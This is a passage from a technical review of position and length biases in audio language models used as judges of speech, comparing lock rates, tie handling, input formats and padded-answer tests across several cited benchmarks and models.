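| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
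| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Voxtral Small | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gold-aligned rates for the same comparisons were:

| Judge | Cleanness | Emotion | Naturalness | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
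| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Voxtral Small | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Gemini 3 Flash did best overall. On cleanness, it chose the same position (first or second) in both orders for 5% of pairs, and it picked the clean recording in 98% of presentations. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position in both orders for every pair in every task, so its verdicts gave no information about which clip was better.

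In 14 of the 24 judge-task combinations, the judge locked on more than half the pairs, which is worse than random guessing. The gold-aligned rate was above 0.8 in only five combinations, three of them with Gemini 3 Flash.

A judge could show little position bias on one task and a lot on another. Audio Flamingo 3 picked the angry clip in 95% of presentations and locked onto one position in only 10% of the emotion pairs. On cleanness, where people would easily tell the clips apart, it locked onto one position in every pair. Testing it only on emotional speech would have made it look nearly free of position bias.

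GPT-Audio also locked much less on emotion than on the other tasks. The paper's text describes it as locked on all four tasks, with rates of 0.76 or more, but its emotion rate in the results is 0.36. Even so, the formula from the previous section gives an accuracy of only about 56% on the unlocked emotion pairs, not far above chance.

The two Qwen3-Omni models have the same base model and process audio in the same way, differing only in the later stage of training. The Instruct version locked on 27% to 55% of pairs, depending on the task, and the Thinking version locked on 100%. Position bias can therefore differ greatly between closely related judges, and a name like "Qwen3-Omni" doesn't identify which result applies.

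These tests were small, so modest differences between rates may be due to chance. A lock rate of 0.05 on cleanness is 2 pairs out of 40, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 1% to 17%. On naturalness, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 0.42 is 25 pairs out of 60, with an interval of about 30% to 54%. But chance can't explain the difference between Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking. All figures in these two tables are for concatenated input, and some change considerably when the judge receives separate files.

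### A judge trained for the job

The judges discussed so far are general-purpose models. Training a model specifically to compare speech does not guarantee less position bias, since the judge with the largest bias in *ParaPairAudioBench* is a specialised one.

The benchmark consists of 5,175 pairs of human recordings from public collections. Each pair comes with an instruction about style, speaking rate, emphasis, age or gender. An instruction might specify a whisper, a faster pace, stress on a certain word or the voice of an elderly person. The judge picks the clip that better fits the instruction, or declares a tie if the criterion allows one.

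Five judges compared every pair in both orders. Two were commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Audio) and two were open models (Kimi-Audio-7B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B). The fifth was SpeechJudge-7B, which its developers trained to choose the more natural of two clips. Following their method, it produced ten outputs for each pair in each order, and the majority determined its verdict.

All five judges had some position bias. SpeechJudge-7B favoured the second clip, and its accuracy was on average 29.4 points higher when the better clip came second. Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first clip on all five criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the most consistent verdicts, followed by Kimi-Audio, GPT-4o Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and SpeechJudge-7B. The judges rank in the same order for accuracy.

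The 29.4-point gap understates the lean because it includes tie pairs. SpeechJudge-7B was right on fewer than 5% of tie pairs for every criterion that had them, so these pairs could add almost nothing to the gap. Assuming the lean was equally strong on all five criteria, the gap on pairs with a better clip was about 49 points if 29.4 is an average over criteria, or about 55 if it is an average over pairs. Both estimates are rough, but they are far larger than the leans in spoken conversation.

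*ParaPairAudioBench* suggests a possible reason for SpeechJudge-7B's poor performance: its developers trained it to judge naturalness, and the benchmark tests other things. A judge that can barely tell which response is better could easily default to one position. If that were the whole explanation, the position bias might disappear on material closer to its training.

A test from September 2026 makes this less likely. *Multi-Dimensional Prosody Judgment For Live Streaming Speech Synthesis* compares judges of rhythm and intonation in synthetic speech for live streams, including SpeechJudge-GRM, another judge with the SpeechJudge name. The test used 4,170 judgements, ten for each of 417 pairs, balanced between the two orders. SpeechJudge-GRM scores both clips, and it gave the second nearly one point more on average. It preferred the second clip in two thirds of its judgements, a lean of about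 33 points.

Taking a majority vote over ten outputs reduces random variation, but it can strengthen a bias towards one position. Suppose that two clips are equally good and that each output has a two-thirds chance of favouring the second. In a vote of ten, the second clip wins about 79% of the time and the first about 8%, with a draw in the rest.

In the same test, the researchers' own judge, Live-ProsodyJudge, showed almost no difference between the slots. Its training data contained only comparisons that gave consistent results when the answers were swapped, and the winner appeared equally often in each slot. Both measures may have helped, but the researchers didn't test them separately. Specialised training therefore doesn't necessarily make a judge favour one slot, and SpeechJudge's bias may reflect its own training more than a general trait of specialised judges.

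These results don't show how people would have done on the same pairs. Six listeners rated 250 pairs from *ParaPairAudioBench*, but they heard each pair in only one order because they might have remembered it the second time. Du and colleagues' arena votes are the only direct human comparison in these experiments, and they come from a different task.

### What carries over to a new judge

Almost every audio judge shows some order effect. In the two experiments that report lock rates, every judge had a rate above zero on every task, and the lowest was 5%, for Gemini 3 Flash on cleanness. Lin and colleagues also found that the order of the options affected all six LALMs in their multiple-choice tests.

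The direction of the bias is much less predictable, even within one company's models. In conversation, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned towards the first answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash towards neither. Gemini 3 Flash picked the second of two identical clips 65% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-Audio did so 90% of the time, whereas the older GPT-4o-Audio favoured the first clip on most tasks where it had a clear preference. These comparisons mix tasks and input formats, so they don't prove that the newer models reversed the older ones' bias, but they do make it unsafe to assume that a new version has the same bias as its predecessor.

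The size of an effect doesn't transfer well between tasks either. GPT-4o-Audio locked on 13% of the conversation pairs and 50% of the speaking-rate pairs, and Audio Flamingo 3 went from 10% to 100% between two tasks in the same study. A developer therefore needs to run an order-swap test on the exact model version, using the kind of speech and the question that the judge will face. A correction borrowed from another task could even make the bias worse. Giving the second clip a small bonus would have offset GPT-4o-Audio's lean towards the first clip on SOMOS, but it would have added to the model's lean towards the second clip on speaking rate.

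## When does presentation order matter most?

Presentation order seems to matter most when the judge can barely detect the difference between the responses. A tendency to avoid declaring ties, the format in which the judge receives the clips, and tendencies that come from the underlying text model or later training may also contribute. The evidence for these is more mixed, and some of it actually reflects how hard the difference is to detect.

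### Differences that the judge can't detect

Manakul and colleagues tested how difficulty affects GPT-4o-Audio's judgments, using 200 pairs of clips from SOMOS, a dataset of synthetic English speech. They grouped the pairs by the gap between the two clips' human ratings and measured how often the model changed its preference when the clips were swapped. As the gap narrowed, the model switched more often and became less accurate. But the clips in every pair differed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Order could matter more for clips that are only half a point apart.

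They also report order effects of up to 32% for judgements of sound and under 15% for judgements of content. The content figure fits GPT-4o-Audio's lock rate of 13.2% on spoken conversations, but the sound figure is hard to reconcile with their own lock rates of 38.5% on SOMOS and 50.3% on speaking rate. The difference between sound and content is therefore probably larger than they state, although some of it may be due to the tie option, which only the content test and SpeakBench had.

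Manakul and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on position when the choice is hard. A constant bias would produce the same pattern, however. Suppose that a judge scores both clips and always adds a bonus b to the one in the second slot. If clip X would score q points more than clip Y without the bonus, then X's lead is:

X in the first slot: q − b

X in the second slot: q + b

The judge picks X in both orders if q is greater than b, Y in both orders if q is less than −b, and whichever clip is in the second slot if q is in between. The lock rate is the share of pairs whose clips differ by less than the bonus b, so it rises as the differences shrink, even if the bonus stays the same.

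In *Multi-Dimensional Prosody Judgment For Live Streaming Speech Synthesis*, SpeechJudge-GRM gave the second clip an average bonus of 0.98 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If the bonus were the same for every pair, the second clip would win whenever the two scores were otherwise less than about a point apart.

What counts is difficulty for the judge, which can be quite different from difficulty for people. Manakul and colleagues had two annotators do the same tasks as GPT-4o-Audio:

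| Task | Human accuracy | GPT-4o-Audio accuracy | GPT-4o-Audio lock rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 77.8% | 46.9% | 50.3% |
| Quality, synthetic English (SOMOS) | 71.0% | 70.5% | 38.5% |
| Quality, noisy Mandarin (TMHINTQ) | 78.0% | 70.5% | 38.5% |
| Quality, synthetic Thai (ThaiMOS) | 77.5% | 65.5% | 30.5% |

The annotators found speaking rate easier to judge than SOMOS, but GPT-4o-Audio did no better than chance on it and locked on half the pairs. ThaiMOS doesn't fit the pattern, because the model was less accurate on it than on the other two quality tasks but also locked less.

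The strongest evidence comes from comparing two tests in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, a comparison that the paper doesn't make itself. In one test, six judges heard single clips of acted speech and named the emotion from a list of eight. In the other, they heard an angry clip and a neutral one from the same collection, joined into one stream, and picked the emotional one:

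| Judge | Named the emotion correctly, single clips | Lock rate, angry and neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 17% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 27% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 36% |
| Voxtral Small | 17% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 100% |

Among the six judges, those better at naming emotions always locked less (a Spearman correlation of −1). If the two abilities were unrelated, this would happen by chance only once in 720 times. Another audio-only baseline in the same paper puts Voxtral Small ahead of GPT-Audio, which would weaken the correlation to about −0.94. There were only 30 pairs, and emotion is the only property that both tests cover. Still, the result suggests testing whether a judge can identify a property in a single clip before running any order swap. If it can't, its comparisons of that property probably depend on order.

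It would also explain why Audio Flamingo 3 rarely locked when judging emotion but locked on every pair when asked which recording was cleaner. A judge may be able to detect one property and not another, whatever its general ability.

### Ties that the judge doesn't declare

When two clips are equally good, the right verdict is a tie. Nearly half of the pairs in *ParaPairAudioBench* are ties of this kind. For speaking style, either both clips follow the instruction or neither does. For emphasis, neither clip stresses the requested word. These are the accuracies on pairs with a better clip and on ties:

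| Judge | Style, one better | Style, tie | Emphasis, one better | Emphasis, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners (50 pairs per criterion) | 86.0% | 85.3% | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0% | 18.0% | 82.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 69.0% | 3.8% | 74.5% | 15.3% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 81.0% | 10.7% | 79.3% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 54.0% | 17.6% | 65.1% | 10.2% |
| SpeechJudge-7B | 63.4% | 1.7% | 63.0% | 4.7% |

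On ties, all five judges did worse on both criteria than the 33.3% expected from choosing at random among the three possible verdicts. People recognised most of the ties, so the clips weren't especially confusing.

A judge that names a winner on a tie pair can't be basing its choice on the requested property. It may be responding to something irrelevant, such as a more pleasant voice, in which case it will pick the same clip in both orders. Its choice may also be partly random, or it may default to a slot, so that order alone decides the winner. The published results don't separate these cases, so the link between missed ties and position bias is an inference. Anyone with the raw verdicts could test it by counting how often judges picked the same slot in both orders on tie pairs.

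Comparing identical clips isolates the effect of order, because the clips differ in nothing else. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts*, two of the six judges always picked the first copy. Order can therefore decide between equal clips when there is no tie option. The test can't show whether those two judges would have declared a tie if they could.

The results on spoken conversations allow a rough check of the link. The prompt there told the judges to use ties "sparingly", as Manakul and colleagues report. They give the share of cases in which each judge picked the longer or the shorter answer on pairs that people had rated equal. The remainder should be the ties. In this table, the accuracy and lock rate are for conversations in general, not only those that people rated equal:

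| Judge | Ties on pairs that people rated equal | Accuracy | Lock rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.2% | 52.1% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.8% | 55.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 12.8% | 55.6% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7% | 56.1% | 12.6% |

Among the four judges, those that declared more ties locked less, as the explanation predicts. They were also more accurate, so the results fit the difficulty explanation equally well. The two explanations are hard to separate here because missing a tie also lowers a judge's accuracy.

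*ParaPairAudioBench* has one result that counts against a simple link between recognising ties and staying consistent when the order changes. Averaged over the four criteria with ties, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised the most ties, about 30% compared with 25% for Kimi-Audio, but Kimi-Audio was more consistent. Qwen2.5-Omni's tie verdicts may not mean much, though, because on age it was right on 38% of pairs both when one clip was better and when the two were tied, which is not far above guessing.

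The prompt's wording can't be the only reason for missed ties either. *ParaPairAudioBench* requires a tie when there is no meaningful distinction, and the judges still chose a winner most of the time. Changing "sparingly" to something more permissive might help, but it wouldn't necessarily make a judge better at detecting when two clips are equal.

### One audio stream or two files

Manakul and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio was more accurate when they joined the two clips into one stream. With no worked examples in the prompt, its average accuracy over six tasks rose from 60.2% to 65.4%. Most of the gain came from pronunciation (46.0% to 66.0%) and speaking rate (46.9% to 54.2%). Accuracy on the Mandarin and Thai quality tasks didn't change.

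This isn't evidence that concatenation reduces position bias. In the pronunciation task, the model judges whether two recordings of a word match, so its answer can't favour either position. The gain on speaking rate could reflect less position bias, but Manakul and colleagues ran all their order-swap tests on separate files, so they didn't measure position bias with concatenated input.

*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts* credits them with showing that models trained on single audio inputs fall back on position when two clips are concatenated. Neither the 2025 preprint nor the 2026 published version of their paper contains that result. They argue something closer to the opposite, that separate files may hurt performance.

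*ParaPairAudioBench* also tried joining the clips and found no substantial difference in accuracy. It doesn't report the effect on position bias, which can change a lot while accuracy stays the same. The formula for g implies that a judge that is right on half of its unlocked pairs has 50% accuracy at any lock rate.

That leaves *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts* as the only direct test of how the format affects order. It compares both formats for the two judges below:

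| Judge and task | Lock rate, concatenated | Lock rate, separate | Gold-aligned rate, concatenated | Gold-aligned rate, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, cleanness | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, emotion | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, naturalness | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, speaker | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| GPT-Audio, cleanness | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
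| GPT-Audio, emotion | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-Audio, naturalness | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| GPT-Audio, speaker | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Presenting the recordings as separate files cut GPT-Audio's lock rate on cleanness from 0.97 to 0.61, but its gold-aligned rate also fell, to 0.39. This means that on the unlocked pairs it usually chose the noisy recording and was right only about 22% of the time. On naturalness, the lock rate also fell sharply, but the verdicts remained no better than chance.

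Input format seems to matter for Gemini 3 Flash as well as GPT-Audio, although the paper concludes that it matters only for GPT-Audio. The largest change in the table is Gemini 3 Flash's on the speaker task, where the lock rate rose from 0.17 with concatenated input to 1.00 with separate files. With 100 sets of clips, that difference is too large to be chance. The task uses three recordings, a reference and two candidates, and both judges had a lock rate of 1.00 when these arrived as separate files. Three files may be harder to keep apart than two, or there may have been a problem with how the test labelled or passed the files. The paper doesn't discuss the result.

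Neither format is safer in general. Gemini 3 Flash did better on cleanness with one stream, while GPT-Audio locked onto one position less often with two files. An order-swap test should use the format the judge will receive in practice.

### A habit from the text model?

Developers build LALMs on text models, so an LALM could already favor a position before it processes any audio. Lin and colleagues looked for such a preference in multiple-choice tests and found a swing of nearly 24% for Phi-4-Multimodal, but swings of only about 5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni.

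Two of the LALMs were compared with their text-only counterparts to test whether they had inherited position bias. The test used about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of written general-knowledge questions. Voxtral Small had broadly the same preferences among the options as Mistral Small 3.1, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B differed clearly from Qwen2.5-7B. An LALM may therefore keep the position bias of its text counterpart, or training on audio may change that bias.

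A model could favour option A in a multiple-choice quiz and have no preference for the first of two recordings, because the tasks differ. In a quiz, the model picks the one correct statement, normally from four. An audio judge compares two recordings, often on a property unrelated to the words.

Three models appear both in these quizzes and in tests of audio judges, and only one of them leans the same way in both:

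| Model | Multiple-choice questions | Comparing two clips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Tends to favour A and avoid D | Favours the first clip on all five criteria in *ParaPairAudioBench* |
| Voxtral Small | Avoids A | Picks the first of two identical clips 83% of the time |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Usually favours D | No lean between spoken answers |

Voxtral Small is hard to reconcile with the idea that audio models inherit their preferences from their text counterparts. It is the model whose quiz preferences resemble those of its text counterpart, but those preferences do not predict how it judges two clips.

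Quizzes with spoken questions have the same limitation. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 11,200 questions in English, Chinese and Korean. The models were highly sensitive to the order of the options and to the language, but much less sensitive to demographic factors. They suggest that speech can amplify biases a model already has. That may be true of audio judges too, but nobody has yet measured the lock rates of an audio judge and its text counterpart on the same pairs of answers, with the audio judge hearing speech and the text judge reading transcripts.

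### Later training

Models with the same base can have opposite position biases. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen2.5-Omni as SpeechJudge's base model. In *ParaPairAudioBench*, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B consistently favoured the first clip, while SpeechJudge-7B consistently favoured the second. Training SpeechJudge to judge naturalness may have reversed the bias. Its majority vote over ten outputs is an unlikely cause, because a vote would normally strengthen an existing bias.

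The two versions of Qwen3-Omni are an even closer match, because only their later training differs. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts*, the Thinking version locked on every pair and the Instruct version on far fewer. The long reasoning that the Thinking version learned to produce before answering might explain the difference.

The single-clip tests suggest another possible explanation. When asked which of four languages a speaker was using, the Instruct version was right every time and the Thinking version 36% of the time, where chance is 25%. The Thinking version scored 13% on emotion, which is also close to chance. It seems to have got very little from the audio in this set-up, so it may have had only the slot to base its choice on. If so, the real cause is again difficulty, and the later training matters because it weakened the model's use of sound. Researchers could separate the two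 explanations by running the Thinking version with its reasoning cut short and checking whether both the single-clip accuracy and the lock rate improve.

Live-ProsodyJudge, also built on Qwen3-Omni, shows almost no overall preference for either slot. It was trained on Gemini verdicts that stayed the same when the clip order changed. *Multi-Dimensional Prosody Judgment For Live Streaming Speech Synthesis* reports that it preferred the second clip in 50.7% of its own verdicts. That figure rules out a strong lean toward one slot, but the lock rate could still be high, because locks on the first and second slots could cancel out.

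## Do audio judges favour longer answers, and is that a mistake?

In tests from 2025, seven audio judges all picked the longer of two spoken answers more often than the shorter one, by between 4 and 20 percentage points. Human listeners also favoured longer answers, and by a wider margin than one of the judges did. A longer answer may be better because it is more complete, so favouring length is a mistake only when the extra speech isn't worth the time it takes to hear. The speech tests don't separate these cases well. Researchers who study text judges have better methods, some of which could also work for speech.

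### Answers that people rated equal

Manakul and colleagues ran their length test, which uses pairs of answers that people had rated equal, on four judges. These are the shares of cases in which each judge picked the longer or the shorter answer, with ties making up the rest:

| Judge | Picked longer | Picked shorter | Difference | Longer answer's share of non-tie verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
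| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.0% | 34.2% | +19.8 points | 61.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.7% | 39.1% | +16.6 points | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 49.3% | 37.9% | +11.4 points | 56.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.7% | 34.6% | +10.1 points | 56.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the strongest preference for length, although it was the only one of the four that did not favour either slot. A judge that does well on an order swap can therefore still have a large length bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest difference, partly because it declared the most ties. When it named a winner, it chose the longer answer about as often as GPT-4o-Audio.

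Manakul and colleagues report that the preference is statistically significant for all four judges (p < 0.01). Whether that holds depends on the number of pairs. Ties make up about 20% of their data, so the 1,000 pairs in their order test would include about 200 ties. With 200 ties, a two-sided sign test gives p < 0.01 only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, p is about 0.1. The full set of 7,800 items would include about 1,560 ties, enough for all four results to fall well below p = 0.01.

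The transcripts in a pair had to differ in length by at least five tokens, about four words or less than two seconds of speech. The test therefore averages over pairs with small and large length gaps, which could hide a stronger preference when the gap is large.

The test covers only judgements of content, because length can also affect how the voice sounds. People voted on written answers, so two answers they rated equal could still differ in pronunciation or rhythm when spoken. A judge scoring the voice might therefore prefer the longer answer because of a real difference.

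### Choices in a listening arena

The MTalk-Bench arena of Du and colleagues also includes pairs in which one answer was clearly better. These are the results for length:

| Evaluator | Picked longer answer | 95% interval | Longer minus shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 56.7% to 60.6% | +17.3 points |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 55.2% to 59.0% | +14.2 points |
| Human listeners | 56.5% | 53.6% to 59.3% | +12.9 points |
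| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 50.1% to 53.9% | +4.1 points |

Du and colleagues overstate these results. They write that all the models have a strong length bias of +17.3 points, substantially greater than the human figure of +12.9, but only Qwen-Omni-Turbo has a bias of +17.3. GPT-4o Realtime's bias is only 1.3 points above the human figure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is almost 9 points below it.

Even the difference between Qwen-Omni-Turbo and the listeners may be due to chance. Their intervals overlap, and their rates differ by 2.1 points with a standard error of about 1.8 (p ≈ 0.23). Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge that clearly differs from the listeners (p ≈ 0.01 by the same calculation), and it favours longer answers less than they do.

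As with the position figures from this study, the intervals for the judges look too narrow. With about 1,500 comparisons, the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro would run from about 49.5% to 54.5%, so the model might have no length preference. The listeners and the models also judged different sets of pairs.

### When is a longer answer better?

Whether favouring longer answers is a mistake depends partly on what the judge is for. If a developer wants to predict which answers listeners will choose, the target is the human rate of 56.5%, and a judge with no preference for length would get too many of those choices wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 52.0% is further from that target than Qwen-Omni-Turbo's 58.6%. If the developer wants to measure quality, the human rate is a less reliable target, because people may overvalue length too.

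People often have good reasons to choose a longer answer. If someone asks how to treat a minor burn, "hold it under cool running water" is correct, but an answer that also explains how long to do this and when to see a doctor is more useful, so a judge that prefers it isn't biased.

Extra words are a greater burden in speech than in text, however, because a reader can skim or skip a paragraph, while a listener usually has to hear it at the speaker's pace. At 150 words a minute, 100 extra words take 40 seconds. In the test by Manakul and colleagues, the people who rated the answers equal had read them. Listeners might have preferred the shorter answer in some of those pairs, which would make the judges' preference for the longer one a bigger mistake than it appears from the figures.

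A model doesn't have to wait for an answer to finish, so nothing about the task discourages it from choosing a long one. Human raters do have to wait, but they may be more patient than real users. The listeners in MTalk-Bench were paid to assess other people's conversations and didn't need the answers themselves. Someone who wants to know when the next train leaves may be much less tolerant of a long introduction.

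Du and colleagues also compared the duration of systems' answers with their final scores. Very short answers scored badly, which suggests that an answer needs a minimum length to give its reasoning and evidence. Past that point, extra length brought little benefit and often added repetition or digressions. Because the systems differ in much more than length, the comparison doesn't prove that lengthening or shortening a particular answer would change its score. It does suggest that preferring the longer answer could be reasonable when a judge compares a five-word reply with a full sentence, and a mistake when both answers are complete.

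### How much of an answer is necessary?

To measure padding more directly, Du and colleagues calculated the content density of answers at each of three turns in a conversation. GPT-4o Realtime went through the answer clause by clause and decided whether each clause could go without losing critical information. Content density is the share of the answer's words that are in the clauses it kept. These are some of the results:

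| Source of answers | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 98.8% | 92.4% | 77.5% |
| Doubao | 91.6% | 86.5% | 82.1% |
| Step-Audio-Chat | 86.8% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 92.2% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Human speakers | 81.3% | 75.3% | 69.6% |

Across the ten systems and the human speakers, average density fell from 85% in the first turn to 75% in the second and 71% in the third. Only Step-Audio-Chat improved between the second and third turns. Du and colleagues also report that later answers were longer. By this measure, about 15% of the words are unnecessary in the first turn and about 29% in the third, so a preference for longer answers is harder to defend late in a conversation.

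They suggest that systems use the extra words to recover from a drop in quality at the second turn. The evidence for this is mixed. All ten systems scored lower at the second turn than at the first, and seven improved at the third, but only GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio-Plus-Vanilla finished with higher scores than they started with. GPT-4o Realtime became wordier between the second and third turns, with its density falling by 15 points, but its quality score also fell, from 88.3 to 84.9.

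There are two reasons to treat the density figures with caution. GPT-4o Realtime judged which clauses were necessary but was also one of the systems under test, and its own first answers received the highest density. The measure is also strict, counting almost a fifth of human speakers' words as unnecessary in turn 1 and nearly a third in turn 3. Some of those words may have been polite or sympathetic, and some repetition may help a listener who can't look back at the previous sentence.

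Density also doesn't determine which answer is better. Suppose one answer has 60 words and a density of 80%, while another has 100 words and a density of 60%. The first contains 48 necessary words and the second contains 60. At 150 words a minute, the longer answer takes 16 seconds more and adds 12 necessary words. Whether those words are worth the extra time depends on their content and how much of a hurry the listener is in.

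### Padded and shortened answers

If researchers make an answer longer without adding anything useful, a good judge shouldn't prefer the longer version. *Judging the Judges* does this with 50 text answers, pairing each with a version that is about 2.8 times as long but contains no new facts, so the correct verdict is a tie. Another 25 pairs match a full answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. In these pairs, a good judge should choose the longer answer because it is more complete.

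Each type of judge should produce a different pair of results:

| Type of judge | Padded pairs | Shortened pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Responds only to length | Picks the longer answer | Picks the longer answer |
| Responds only to quality | Declares a tie or picks the shorter answer | Picks the longer answer |
| Ignores both | No preference | Picks the longer answer about half the time |

Llama 3.3 70B favoured the padded version over the original by 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o favoured the original by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 4 by 12. With 50 pairs, a 12-point lead is six pairs, so Claude Sonnet 4's preference for shorter answers may be due to chance. On the shortened pairs, all five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

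The padded pairs are evidence that the judges' preference for padding can't be due to length alone. A judge that responded only to length would score +100 points on them, and even Llama 3.3 70B scored far below that. *Judging the Judges* draws this conclusion from the shortened pairs, but they don't support it, because a judge that responded only to length would also choose the complete answer every time.

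The paper also contains an older claim that all five judges preferred the shorter answer in padded pairs, which contradicts its corrected results. The padded answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so an earlier calculation mixed the effect of length with the effect of position. The same mistake could easily happen with audio, where position bias is often larger.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether length affects how often reward models, which score answers to train other models, choose the right solution to a maths problem over a wrong one. It uses a rewriting prompt to make solutions at least two to three times longer without changing the final answer. DeBERTa, an older type of model, chose the right solution 83.7% of the time when it was the long one and 49.5% when it was the short one. The other four models did better when the right solution was short. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for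 example, chose correctly 81.2% of the time when the right solution was short and 56.2% when it was long. A bias against length can therefore cause about as many errors as a bias towards it.

More informative answers aren't always better either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies models that judge answers about images, and separates a preference for informative answers from a preference for long ones. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to just above chance. The judges had been relying on how much an answer said, without checking enough of it against the image. An audio judge could make a similar mistake by choosing a detailed answer that misses the user's tone of voice.

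### Making the weaker answer longer

A judge might reject artificial padding as obvious filler and still favour length in ordinary answers. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used text closer to real writing. Practising lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The better document was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers' preference for better documents could have been a preference for longer ones.

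To test this, the researchers kept the excellent document and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. Its target length was:

new length = 2 × length of excellent document − length of original weaker document

If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 500, the new version of the weaker one would have about 1,500, making it the longer document by the same 500 words. Twelve of the lawyers came back and made 300 judgements on altered versions of pairs they had seen before. They had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time when it was longer, but chose it only 43.7% of the time when it was shorter.

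Yang and colleagues use a simple model to separate the part of the preference that goes with length, L, from the rest, Q:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about 66% of the excellent documents' original advantage over chance is associated with length. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 44% to 94%.

This doesn't mean that 66% of the preference was bias, because the model wrote the longer versions from scratch and they may have contained more useful analysis than the originals. The calculation also assumes that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Still, experienced professionals usually preferred the supposedly weaker work once it was longer, so even expert human verdicts may not be a neutral standard for length.

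The size of the length difference seemed to matter less to the lawyers than which document was longer. In the original comparisons, they chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (962 words or more). The rates in between were slightly higher, with no clear trend.

### Judges and people on the same pairs

Mikhailov and colleagues tested text judges on answers that nobody had padded or rewritten. The judges picked the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people on the same pairs. Unlike the lawyers, these judges were affected by how much the lengths differed. When judging overall quality, they picked the longer answer about as often as people did if the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 percentage points more often than people if it was at least twice as long.

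The excess also depended on the question, ranging from 1.4 points for relevance to 6.5 for naturalness. This makes some sense as a sign of bias, because a longer answer can easily be more relevant by covering more of the request, but it has less reason to sound more human. Du and colleagues combine content, emotion and background sound in their length figures, so their results can't show whether audio judges follow the same pattern.

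In Hindi, the judges picked the longer answer 2.8 percentage points less often than the human annotators did, because the annotators picked it 77% of the time. A judge could therefore look biased towards longer answers in one language and against them in another, even if it picked them about as often in both.

Three text judges appear in both this study and *Judging the Judges*, and the two methods rank them differently:

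| Text judge | Preference for padded version | Picks of longer answer, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points | +9.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points | +2.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points | +6.6 points |

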